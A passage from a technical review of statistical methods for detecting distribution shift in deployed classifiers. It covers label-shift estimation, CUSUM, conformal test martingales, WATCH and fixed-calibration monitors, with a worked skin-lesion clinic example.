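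Monitors that compress each input to a single score can miss changes in the inputs too. Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, considers monitors that bet on how each case's score ranks among the earlier ones. If the cases are independent, such a monitor can't detect a shift that preserves the distribution of the score. Szabadváry trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its highest class probability as the score, then replaced each digit in the stream with a handwritten letter, picked at random from the five letters with the closest scores. The monitor's wealth looked just as it did for digits. When the letters were not matched by score, the wealth grew exponentially.

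The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sets the best possible growth rate, splits in the same way. One part comes from the change in the score's distribution, and the rest comes from changes among inputs with equal scores. A monitor on the score can use only the first part.

### What a changed flag rate means

Label shift keeps P(X | Y) fixed, so the distribution of inputs in deployment is a mixture of known parts:

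P_T(x) = Σ_y P_T(y)·P(x | y).

If the label frequencies P_T(y) don't change, neither does the left-hand side, so a change in the inputs implies a change in the label frequencies. Tenzer and colleagues rely on this argument when they test label frequencies with their imputed e-statistic, covered in a later section.

The reverse needs another condition. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the inputs determine the label frequencies if the classes' input distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others, with negative weights allowed. With two classes, the distributions only need to differ. Lecestre (2025) imposes the same linear independence condition in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*.

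With three classes, a change in class frequencies can go undetected for less obvious reasons. Suppose one type of lesion looks like a mole half the time and like a melanoma half the time. If the frequencies of moles, melanomas and this third type change from 40, 40 and 20 percent to 30, 30 and 40 percent, the distribution of photographs stays the same, so no test on the photographs can detect that the third type has doubled in frequency.

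With two classes, the calculation is short. A model's flag rate is

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR,

where π is the prevalence (the share of cases that are cancerous), TPR is the true-positive rate (the share of cancerous lesions that the model flags) and FPR is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless lesions that it flags). Under label shift both rates stay fixed, so

π = (flag rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

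A hospital might use a stricter model than the clinic's, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05. A flag rate of 0.20 would then imply a prevalence of (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.20, and a flag rate of 0.40 would imply about 0.47. At the clinic, where the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.1, the same flag rates imply prevalences of 0.125 and 0.375.

But the hospital's flag rate can also reach 40 percent while the prevalence stays at 0.20. If a new camera raises the FPR to 0.30, the flag rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40. The population may also have changed while the probability of cancer given a flag or a pass stayed the same. This is covariate shift with the model's answer as the input. The table compares these explanations.

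| What happened at the hospital | Flag rate | Prevalence | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Label shift: TPR and FPR stay fixed | 40% | 47% | 12% |
| Covariate shift: cancer rates among flagged and passed cases stay fixed | 40% | 35% | 11% |
| New camera: FPR rises to 0.30 | 40% | 20% | 28% |

With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the camera causes a harmful shift. Without any assumptions, a flag rate of 40 percent is compatible with every error rate from 0 to 100 percent, because the flagged lesions could be exactly the cancerous ones or exactly the harmless ones.

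If cases are independent, the flags have the same distribution in the last three rows, so an e-process against "the flag rate is 20 percent" behaves the same way in all three. With the best bet, it reaches 20 after about 29 cases, as in the previous section. The alarm is correct in each row because the flag rate has changed. Under label shift, the same process is also an e-process against "the prevalence is 20 percent", because a prevalence of 20 percent then implies a flag rate of 20 percent. But if the camera has changed and the hospital takes the alarm to mean that the prevalence has changed, the false-alarm probability is 1 instead of α.

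*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to identify P(Y | X) in deployment, and therefore the accuracy of any classifier. For covariate shift, the new inputs must also stay within the range of the old ones. But a method that relies on one assumption may be useless when the other holds instead.

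Some weaker assumptions also suffice. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that the labels and a few input features may change together, while the distribution of the remaining features given these stays fixed. At the hospital, age and cancer frequency might both change while photographs of a given diagnosis at a given age stay the same. The new distribution is identifiable under this assumption if a linear-independence condition also holds. If every feature may change, the assumption rules nothing out, and the new distribution is no longer identifiable. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies another assumption that combines covariate and label shift.

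### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the prevalence formula to any number of classes. Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs only the model's predictions, labelled source data that the model was not trained on, and unlabelled deployment data. It has three steps:

1. On the source data, estimate the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of cases with prediction i and true label j.
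2. On the deployment data, compute the vector μ of prediction frequencies.
3. Solve C·w = μ. Each entry w_j estimates the ratio of label j's new frequency to its old one.

In the hospital example, the rows of C are (0.16, 0.04) for flags and (0.04, 0.76) for passes, with cancerous cases in the first column. With μ = (0.4, 0.6), the solution is w = (2.33, 0.67). Cancer is therefore 2.33 times as common as before, which again gives a prevalence of 47 percent.

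The method assumes label shift, source data that contain every label found in deployment, and an invertible confusion matrix. For two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the TPR and FPR differ and both labels occur in the source data. The method still works if the model is biased or inaccurate, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. If the observed share of flagged lesions is off by three percentage points, the hospital's estimate of prevalence is off by four. With a model that flags 30 percent of cancerous lesions and 20 percent of harmless ones, the same three-point error would put the estimate off by 30 points.

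The error bound in Lipton and colleagues' paper has the same structure. With n labelled source cases, m unlabelled deployment cases and k classes, the squared error of w is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(‖w‖²·log n/n + k·log m/m)/σ²,

where σ is the smallest singular value of C and shrinks as the model's predictions become less informative. More unlabelled data reduce only the second term. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, prove for two classes that no estimator can avoid this limit. Its worst-case squared error cannot shrink faster than the larger of 1/n and 1/m, so a clinic with few labelled source cases can't make up for them with a million unlabelled photographs.

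Lipton and colleagues detect a shift by using a two-sample test to compare the model's outputs on source and deployment data. They removed some of the fives from a source set of handwritten digits and tested whether the outputs differed from those on complete data. With half the fives removed, their test had more power than a kernel test on the images and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. Each of these tests is valid only if it is run once.

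The error bound also assumes a fixed sample size. For two classes, a confidence sequence is an anytime-valid alternative. In the previous section, 30 flags in 100 cases gave a confidence sequence of 17 to 46 percent for the flag rate. Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.75 gives a range of 16 to 55 percent for the hospital's prevalence. This range is also anytime-valid if label shift holds and the hospital knows its TPR and FPR exactly.

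Turning scores into flags also discards information. In experiments, Garg and colleagues found that a maximum-likelihood method using the model's probabilities had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than black-box shift estimation, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the gap to the coarseness of the confusion matrix. Unlike the confusion matrix, however, the likelihood method needs well-calibrated probabilities.

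The formula for two classes dates back to epidemiology in the 1960s. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) warns that most favourable reports on the formula come from controlled settings in which label shift holds. Lipton and colleagues also used such a setting, resampling images by class. Their experiments show that the method works when its assumption is true, but provide no evidence that the assumption is true in practice.

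### Detecting label shift one case at a time

Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, update their evidence after every unlabelled case. Let s(x) be the model's estimate of the probability that case x is positive under source conditions. For a change in prevalence from π to π′, they compute

λ(x) = (π′/π)·s(x) + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))·(1 − s(x)).

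If s(x) is the true source probability and label shift holds, λ(x) is the likelihood of the input x after the change divided by its likelihood before. If the rate at the hospital rises from 20 to 47 percent, a case with a score of 0.9 gives a factor of about 2.2, and one with a score of 0.05 gives 0.75.

The factors feed a statistic called CUSUM, which starts at R₀ = 1 and follows

R_t = max(1, R_{t−1})·λ(X_t).

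It raises an alarm when R_t reaches a threshold. Taking the maximum keeps losses before the change from accumulating. If the new prevalence π′ is unknown, Evans and G'Sell average products of factors over a range of values for it, much like the mixture method for bets.

This procedure is not anytime-valid. It limits false alarms through the average run length, the mean number of cases before an alarm when nothing changes. In most of their comparisons, they set this to about 500. The waiting time for a CUSUM false alarm is typically close to exponential, so about 63 percent of unchanged streams would raise an alarm within 500 cases, and eventually all would. Their theorems show that the expected times to an alarm approach those of the exact likelihood ratio as the classifier's training set grows.

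The factors themselves can support an anytime-valid test. Under source conditions, the mean of λ(X) is 1 if the mean score equals π, even if individual scores are wrong. If the cases are also independent, the product of the factors, without the maximum, is a test martingale, and the threshold 1/α bounds the false-alarm probability. The clinic's flags would not meet the condition on the mean score if used as scores of 1 and 0, because f flags 20 percent of cases although only 12.5 percent are cancerous. If the clinic used these scores to bet on a rise in prevalence to 37.5 percent, the mean factor would be 3 × 0.2 + 0.714 × 0.8 ≈ 1.17, and the bound would fail.

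Evans and G'Sell tested their method on data from 5,720 children and teenagers with fever at three Vietnamese hospitals, 30 percent of whom had dengue. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these patients, using symptoms and blood counts, and resampled the rest to simulate an outbreak that abruptly raised the share with dengue to 68 percent. With an average run length of 500, CUSUM on the true diagnoses took about 12 cases to detect the outbreak, and CUSUM on a rapid antigen test took 19. Using the classifier's probabilities took about 26, roughly double the delay with true diagnoses, whether or not the method was given the new prevalence. Using its yes-or-no predictions took longer. But resampling by diagnosis guarantees label shift, so these results may be too optimistic for a real outbreak.

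Their simulations also cover settings where label shift fails. Inputs come from two Gaussian classes centred at (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), and the share of the second class rises from 40 to 70 percent. If the centres stay fixed, the mean detection delay is 29 cases. If they move to (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), the delay is 70 cases, close to the 64 for a general-purpose change detector on the same classifier's scores. If they move to (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), the delay is 541 cases, compared with 177 for the general-purpose detector. That is longer than the method's average run length of 500, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes. The overall mean of each coordinate rises only from 0.60 to 0.65, because the shift in the centres cancels most of the effect of the new class frequencies.

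### Checking the assumption without labels

The flag rate alone is a weak test of the label shift assumption. At the hospital, every flag rate between 5 and 80 percent corresponds to some prevalence, so only a rate outside that range, such as 3 or 85 percent, would refute the assumption.

A score with many possible values allows a better test. Under label shift, the distribution of deployment scores must be a mixture of the source distributions for positive and negative cases. Vaz and colleagues find the mixture closest to the deployment scores, measure the remaining gap, and simulate how large a gap chance alone would produce. In four simulated settings, their test kept its 5 percent error rate under label shift and usually had high power to detect other kinds of shift. Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check that reweights the source cases by the estimated w and compares them with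 the deployment inputs.

A rejection is evidence against label shift, but a good fit is weak evidence for it. Vaz and colleagues give an example in which the scores of negative cases change to match those of positive cases. If the hospital's new camera made every harmless lesion look cancerous, all the scores would fit a prevalence of 100 percent and the test would not detect the problem. More generally, any distribution of inputs is compatible with any P(Y | X), so a good fit cannot rule out a change in the labels that violates the label-shift assumption. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that checking whether P(Y | X) has stayed the same requires labelled data from both the source and deployment. The same limit applies to *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), discussed in a later section, which tests whether incoming data are consistent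 with a proposed correction.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the label shift assumption often holds only approximately. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Where a disease was more common, tests tended to have both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. One reason may be that populations differ in more than prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites an exercise test for heart disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17 in patients with lower blood pressure but only by 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

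The same article cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, in which the FPR rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. These figures come from comparing different studies, so they may not apply to one hospital over time. If they did, and the hospital's TPR stayed at 0.8, its flag rate of 40 percent would mean a prevalence of 39 to 45 percent, instead of the 47 percent calculated by assuming label shift.

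## Ranking each new input among all earlier ones

To bet on flags, as in the earlier sections, the clinic must know its source flag rate exactly, and a flag is a crude summary of a photograph. A **conformal test martingale** avoids both problems. The clinic reduces each input to a finer score, ranks that score among all the scores so far, and bets on the rank. When nothing has changed, the ranks follow a known distribution, even if the distribution of the scores is unknown.

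### From a photograph to a bet

Suppose the clinic starts with a pool of scores from 100 source cases. For each new case, the monitor takes four steps:

1. Compute a score s from the input, without using the label.
2. Add s to the pool and compute the **conformal p-value**, p = (number of scores above s + u × number of scores equal to s)/(size of the pool). Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and s counts as equal to itself.
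3. Put p into a **betting function** h, which is nonnegative and has an integral of 1 between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the wealth by h(p).

If the first new photograph scores higher than 97 of the source cases and lower than the other three, then p = (3 + u)/101. With u = 0.4, p is about 0.034, and the betting function h(p) = 1.5 − p multiplies the wealth by about 1.47.

Many scores would work. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) use the entropy of an image classifier's predicted probabilities, which is high when the prediction is not confident, and also mention the likelihood that a density model assigns to the input. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses the distance from an encoded input to its nearest neighbour. The scoring rule must not depend on the order of the cases, and the source scores should come from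 cases that f was not trained on. A model's predictions are usually more confident on its training data, so new cases would otherwise look unusual even without a shift.

The function 1.5 − p belongs to the family 1 + b(0.5 − p), with b between −2 and 2. The monitor bets that scores have risen when b is positive and that they have fallen when b is negative. Scores can fall when a model is overconfident on unfamiliar images. The monitor can learn b from earlier p-values by the methods described earlier. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the capital among the bets b = 1, 0 and −1. After each case, it takes a fixed fraction of the total and shares it equally among the three bets, so the monitor can change direction quickly. It averages five versions, with fractions from 0.0001 to 1. In the version with fraction 1, the gains and losses of the three bets always cancel,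 so its wealth stays at 1 and the average never falls below 0.2.

### Why the p-values are independent

The null hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards are not independent. If patients send two photographs of the same lesion in a row, the stream is not exchangeable, because neighbouring cases resemble each other more than distant ones do. The monitor could then raise an alarm even though the population has not changed.

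The p-values are independent even though each case stays in the pool and affects all later comparisons. An example with three different scores shows why. The scores can arrive in six orders, all equally probable under exchangeability. The second score ranks first or second among the first two, and the third ranks first, second or third among all three. Each of the six combinations of these ranks occurs in exactly one order, so the rank of the second score gives no information about the rank of the third.

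Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the general result by looking backwards in time:

1. Suppose somebody reveals the first t scores without their order, and all later scores in order.
2. Each of the first t scores is equally likely to be the one that arrived at time t, so its rank is uniform on 1, …, t.
3. Every later rank is already determined, because it does not depend on the order of the first t scores.

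The rank at time t is therefore independent of all later ranks. Since this holds for every t, all the ranks are independent. The random number u spreads each rank evenly over an interval of length 1/t, which makes the p-value exactly uniform between 0 and 1.

If a monitor counts each tie in full instead of randomising ties, its p-values are slightly too large on average, so it can use only betting functions that never increase with p. Randomising ties removes this restriction, but two clinics with identical data could then raise alarms at different times.

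Since the next p-value is uniform whatever the earlier ones were, the mean of h(p) equals the integral of h, which is 1. The wealth is therefore a test martingale, and Ville's inequality applies. The argument holds for bets that depend on earlier p-values, but not for bets that depend on the raw scores, because the next p-value need not be uniform given those scores.

### How changed cases dilute the evidence

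Because every new score joins the pool, the monitor soon compares changed cases mainly with one another. Shaer and colleagues call this test-time contamination.

An extreme change could push every later score above all 100 source scores. When the t-th changed case then arrives, the pool holds 100 source scores and t changed ones, including the new one. No source score is higher than the new score, and its rank among the changed scores is uniform, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and t/(100 + t). By t = 100, changed cases make up half the pool, and the p-values range up to 0.5.

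| Changed cases so far | Range of the p-value | Average p-value | Growth rate with h(p) = 1.5 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 900 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.016 |
| 1,900 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.475 | −0.014 |

Contamination hardly matters for such a large change if the monitor starts with a wealth of 1, because the wealth reaches the threshold of 20 after about eight changed cases. But with this fixed bet, the wealth stops growing after about 1,300 changed cases and then falls, which may mislead someone who looks at it much later. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn of the same effect, in which the shifted distribution becomes the "new normal".

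For milder changes, contamination can prevent an alarm altogether. Suppose that a changed score exceeds a random source score with probability 0.5 + d, and that the pool held n scores before the change. The average p-value of the t-th changed case is then

0.5 − d·n/(n + t),

because only n of the n + t comparisons are with unchanged cases. If the p-values average 0.5 − δ for a small δ, the best linear bet has a growth rate of about 6δ². Adding this up over the first T changed cases gives a gain in log wealth of roughly

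6d²·nT/(n + T).

However long the monitor runs, this expression stays below 6d²n. If scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, d is about 0.07. With n = 100, the total gain is just under the 3.0 needed for an alarm at α = 0.05, so the monitor would need some luck to raise one, even with the best linear bet at every step. With n = 1,000, it would need about 110 changed cases. If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, d is about 0.14, and about 36 changed cases are enough with n = 100.

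Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that contamination is worst when the change comes early, because unchanged deployment cases also count towards n. Shaer and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with a change at the 300th case, where the p-values moved sharply away from 0.5 and then drifted back towards it. They also note that conformal test martingales have no general guarantee of ever detecting a shift.

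Remedying this by comparing every new score with the same 100 source scores, and never adding to the pool, makes the p-values dependent, so the argument for the false-alarm bound fails. The next section covers methods that solve this problem.

### Missed harm and benign alarms

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested conformal martingales in Appendix A.2, using their two overlapping Gaussian classes with centres two units apart. The classifier was optimal for a source distribution with 25 percent of the data in class 1. Their score fell as the classifier gave more probability to labels it ranked above the true one. Because the score used the true label, these martingales had information about errors that a label-free monitor lacks. The betting function was the average of a·p^(a−1) over all a between 0 and 1, which is largest for very small p-values. They plotted 50 runs in each of five settings.

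| Setting | Share of class 1 | Type of shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 75% from the first case | Harmful | Wealth did not grow |
| Warm start | 25% for 100 cases, then 75% | Harmful | Alarms in a small fraction of runs |
| Slow drift | 10% to 45%, in steps of 5 points every 75 cases | Benign | Low power |
| Slow drift | 50% to 85%, in steps of 5 points every 75 cases | Harmful | Low power, similar to the benign drift |
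| Fast drift | 10% to 90%, in steps of 20 points every 150 cases | Harmful | Consistent detection |

At the cold start, the classifier's error was twice its source level, but the martingale had been given no source data. The stream was stable from its first case, so it was exchangeable and the null hypothesis was true. A conformal martingale that starts with an empty pool can't detect a difference between validation and deployment if the deployment distribution stays the same.

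The warm start corrects this, but the pool holds only 100 source cases. For this shift, d is again about 0.07, so by the formula above, a linear bet would accumulate too little evidence for a reliable alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas used a different betting function, but contamination probably explains much of the weak result.

The two slow drifts show why these martingales don't separate harmful shifts from benign ones. In both, the share of class 1 rises by 35 percentage points, which raises the error from 9 to 18 percent in the drift that Podkopaev and Ramdas call benign and from 19 to 29 percent in the harmful one. A conformal martingale measures how far new data depart from earlier data, and that departure is nearly the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a monitor has to compare the error with a fixed limit.

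### Splitting the evidence with labels

An alarm also doesn't show which part of the distribution has changed. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) splits the evidence into two components for classification problems where the labels are available. One component detects changes in P(X | Y), such as when a new variant of COVID-19 has different symptoms. Vovk calls this concept shift, although the term usually refers to changes in P(Y | X). The other component detects label shift.

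For the P(X | Y) component, the monitor ranks each case only among cases with the same label, so it compares a cancerous lesion's score only with the scores of other cancerous lesions. The p-values stay uniform and independent when label frequencies change, so label shift alone does not break the false-alarm bound. The labels can even follow a strong pattern. In handwritten English, the letter after a "q" is nearly always a "u", but the different examples of "u" may still be exchangeable with one another.

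For the label-shift component, all cases with the same label get the same score, such as their class's average. The monitor ranks these scores in the usual way, so its p-values depend on the sequence of labels.

Vovk proves that multiplying the two components' e-values is safe here, although multiplying two e-values from the same case is normally unsafe, as the duplicate photographs showed. If the data are exchangeable and the components use independent random numbers to break ties, the p-values from both components are all independent and uniform. The product of the two martingales is then a test martingale, and its log wealth is the sum of the components' log wealths.

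Vovk applied the method to 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a dataset known not to be exchangeable. The score was the distance to the nearest image of a different digit divided by the distance to the nearest image of the same digit. An ordinary conformal martingale finished with wealth above 10¹⁸. The P(X | Y) component reached about 10¹⁰ and began rising only in the last 2,007 images, which originally formed a separate test set. The label-shift component finished higher than the ordinary martingale, so label shift alone could account for the evidence against exchangeability. The product of the two components finished far higher still.

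These figures depend on several choices. Vovk picked the betting parameters partly because they worked well on this dataset, and other scores often gave qualitatively different results. The two components also shared a random seed, which violates the condition on ties, though Vovk reports that this had little effect. The method can't be used without labels, because the monitor needs them to sort the cases by class.

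### Tolerating a mild covariate shift

If the clinic starts to serve a retirement community, its stream is no longer exchangeable. An ordinary conformal martingale may then raise an alarm even if f works just as well for the new patients. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH (Weighted Adaptive Testing for Changepoint Hypotheses) to adapt to such a change and raise an alarm only if adapting fails.

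WATCH's main martingale ranks prediction errors, such as |y − f(x)| for a numerical prediction, so it needs the true label of every case. It weights each error in the pool by an estimate of P_T(x)/P_S(x), the ratio of the input's density in deployment to its density on the source distribution, whereas an ordinary p-value counts every error equally.

Suppose the pool contains 80 younger and 20 older patients, and every older patient has a larger error than every younger one. After the change, half the new patients are older. For an older patient with a typical error for that group, about 10 of the 100 scores are larger, so the ordinary p-value is about 0.10. Half of all new p-values lie below 0.2, so the ordinary martingale grows. The correct weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older patients and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger ones. The ten larger scores then have a total weight of 25 out of 100, which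 gives a p-value of about 0.25. With these weights, the new p-values are uniform again.

The weighted martingale tests the null hypothesis that P(Y | X) has stayed fixed and the estimated density ratio is correct. It therefore raises an alarm after a concept shift, but also after a covariate shift that the weights can't correct. This happens if new patients are much older than anyone in the pool, because reweighting can't add the missing cases. It can also happen if the density ratio estimator is too simple. In one synthetic example, weights from logistic regression led to an alarm, while weights from a neural network adapted to the same shift and prevented one.

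A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, decides when to begin adapting. It ranks nearest-neighbour distances in the ordinary way. When its wealth passes a preset threshold, WATCH starts to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from new ones, and derives the weights from the classifier's probabilities. Comparing the two martingales also suggests a cause:

| Main martingale | Input martingale | Suggested diagnosis |
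|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Covariate shift that the weights correct |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| High | Low | Concept shift |

In simulated shifts on medical expenditure data, the average paths over 100 runs followed this pattern. But identifying the type of shift is less reliable than detecting that one occurred. A concept shift combined with a mild covariate shift can also push both martingales up, and the input martingale may be low only because its score was insensitive or because changed cases had diluted its pool of earlier inputs.

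The clinic can compute the input martingale and the weights without labels. The main martingale requires labels, so without them the clinic has only an ordinary input monitor.

The false-alarm bound may also fail to hold. To save computation, WATCH stops adding cases to the pool once it begins to adapt, which makes later p-values dependent. In an appendix, Prinster and colleagues give two ways to restore the bound. The operator can draw a new calibration sample for every case, or assume that the scores in the pool have exactly the same distribution as the source scores. With a finite pool, this assumption holds only approximately.

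Prinster and colleagues used three datasets, on medical expenditure, superconductors and bicycle hire, to test whether WATCH tolerates benign shifts. Each stream had 3,000 cases, with a covariate shift after the 500th. They measured coverage, the share of prediction intervals that contain the true value, against a target of 90 percent. After the shift, the unadapted method's coverage rose, so its predictions became safer. The ordinary martingale's average path still crossed the alarm threshold on all three datasets. WATCH's average path did not, and its intervals became narrower while coverage stayed on target.

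They then simulated harmful concept shifts and set the false-alarm probability to 1 percent. WATCH's mean detection delays were 121, 176 and 183 cases, compared with 514, 985 and 685 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's betting test of the rise in coverage errors. Ordinary conformal martingales were just as fast as WATCH, so the weights do not explain the difference. The null hypotheses may explain part of it. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs evidence that the error rate has risen, whereas a conformal martingale can use any change in the distribution of the scores, even one that makes coverage too high.

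The results on corrupted images are mixed. Averaged over ten runs and all types of corruption, WATCH cut unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 on handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 on mildly corrupted photographs. At the highest severity, it reduced the mean delay from 170 to 130 cases, but at the lowest severity the delay rose from 177 to 188. It also missed slightly more shifts than the ordinary martingale on the digits and the mildly corrupted photographs, and slightly fewer at higher severities. To improve the weights, Prinster and colleagues had mixed some corrupted images into the clean validation data, which an operator can't do in advance without knowing what kind of corruption to expect.

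## Comparing inputs with a fixed calibration sample

A fixed calibration sample, such as the clinic's 100 source scores, never includes changed cases, unlike the growing pool in the previous section. In Shaer and colleagues' simulation of contamination, ranks against such a sample stayed high for all 2,000 changed cases. But these ranks depend on one another even when nothing has changed, so the clinic needs a different way to bet on them.

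### Why the ranks become dependent

The smallest example has one calibration score Y and two new scores, X₁ and X₂. If nothing has changed, all six orderings of the three scores are equally likely, so X₁ exceeds Y with probability 1/2. Y is lowest in two of the six orderings, so both new scores exceed it with probability 1/3. Once the clinic has seen that X₁ exceeds Y, the probability that X₂ does too is therefore (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. A high first rank suggests that Y is low, and a low Y makes later ranks more likely to be high.

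A larger calibration sample reduces this effect but does not remove it. Let p̂_t be the share of calibration scores at or below the t-th new score. High scores now give values near 1, whereas they gave small p-values in the previous section. Given the calibration sample, p̂₁, p̂₂, … are independent, but their mean is usually not 0.5. It typically differs from 0.5 by about 1/√(12n), where n is the size of the calibration sample. For n = 100, the difference is about 0.029.

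A monitor that learns its bets will exploit this error. The best linear bet on it has an average growth rate of about 1/(2n), so the wealth can reach 20 after roughly 6n cases. For the clinic, that is 600 cases plus the time needed to learn the bet. The resulting alarm would reflect only the difference between the calibration sample and the source distribution. With continuous scores and a learning rule such as the online Newton step, a false alarm is certain in the long run.

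Shaer and colleagues simulated this naive monitor on normal data without a shift, and its false-alarm rate exceeded α even with large calibration samples. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the dependence also invalidates Fisher's combination test, which pools many p-values into one.

### A confidence band and a penalty on each bet

In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) passed the entropy of a classifier's predictions through an estimate of the source distribution function and bet on the result. They used the evidence from these bets to adapt the classifier to the new data, but did not penalize the bets for errors in the estimate. Shaer and colleagues added this penalty and call the resulting method a **conditional conformal test martingale**.

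Let F(x) be the probability that a source score is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of calibration scores that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the whole function F with probability at least 1 − δ:

|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for all x, with ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε = √(3.689/2,000) ≈ 0.043. For n = 100 it is about 0.136.

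Each case then multiplies the wealth by

1 + κ(η(p̂_t − 0.5) − |η|ε), with κ = 1/(0.5 + ε).

Here η is the bet, between −1 and 1, and κ keeps the factor between 0 and 2. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, compare the term |η|ε to a tax, because the bettor loses it whatever the outcome. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, a new score above 90 percent of the calibration scores multiplies the wealth by about 1.33. A score above 52 percent of them multiplies it by 0.98, even though the bet was in the right direction.

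When the band holds and nothing has changed, the penalty ensures that the bet has no positive expected gain. If the scores are continuous, F(X_t) is uniform with mean 0.5, so the mean of p̂_t lies within ε of 0.5. The mean of η(p̂_t − 0.5) is then at most |η|ε, which the penalty cancels. Given the calibration sample, the wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality applies.

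The penalty also sets a minimum size for detectable shifts. If a shift moves the mean of p̂_t by less than ε, every bet loses on average, and monitoring for longer doesn't help. For normal scores and δ = 0.05, the smallest detectable rise in the mean score is about 0.15 standard deviations with n = 1,000 and about 0.49 with n = 100, ignoring random variation in the calibration sample. If the shift exceeds the band by a margin Δ, the monitor raises an alarm with probability 1, and the expected time to an alarm grows like 1/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor. Shaer and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a conformal test martingale.

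The band is wider than necessary for this linear bet, because it bounds the error of F̂ at every score at once, while the bet depends only on the mean of p̂_t. With n = 1,000, that mean is within 0.018 of 0.5 for about 95 percent of calibration samples, so a penalty less than half as large would be enough.

Shaer and colleagues learn η with the online Newton step. They replace |η| with a smooth approximation, keep η between −0.5 and 0.5, and set bets smaller than 0.1 to zero so that the monitor doesn't incur the penalty while there is no shift. For images, they also place no bets on the first 50 cases, as a warm-up. Liu and colleagues object that good values for such settings depend on how long the stream stays unchanged, which nobody knows in advance. Their restarting portfolio, covered in the next section, doesn't need these settings.

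In simulations with 1,000 normal calibration scores, Shaer and colleagues' method detected shifts of every size they tried faster than the method that uses a growing pool. They also tested both methods on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, scoring each photograph by the entropy of a classifier's prediction. Their method was faster with 500 or 4,000 calibration photographs but not with 100. With 100, 9 of its 150 runs ended without an alarm after 37,500 corrupted photographs, compared with 4 for the growing pool. They suggest a calibration sample of about 500.

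### Predicting the next rank

Kuang and Xia also keep the calibration sample fixed, but they need no penalty, because they calculate exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, numbered from lowest to highest. Let R_t be the number of the gap that contains the t-th new score, and let N_j be the number of earlier new scores in gap j. Under the null hypothesis, the probabilities for the next rank follow in five steps:

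1. Replace every score x by F(x). This keeps the order and makes all the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The gaps now have lengths W₁, …, W_{n+1}, which add up to 1.
2. If the clinic knew these lengths, the next score would fall in gap j with probability W_j, whatever the earlier ranks were.
3. It doesn't know them, but the gaps between uniform points follow the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, under which all sets of lengths that add up to 1 are equally likely.
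4. The earlier ranks have likelihood W₁^N₁ · … · W_{n+1}^N_{n+1}. By Bayes' rule, the lengths given those ranks follow a Dirichlet(1 + N₁, …, 1 + N_{n+1}) distribution.
5. The mean of W_j is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, which is (n + 1) + (t − 1) = n + t.

Therefore

P(R_t = j | earlier ranks) = (1 + N_j)/(n + t).

Counting gaps gives the same answer. The calibration scores and the t − 1 earlier new scores together divide the line into n + t small gaps, and the next score is equally likely to fall in any of them. A calibration gap that already holds N_j new scores consists of 1 + N_j small gaps, so the next score falls in it with probability (1 + N_j)/(n + t).

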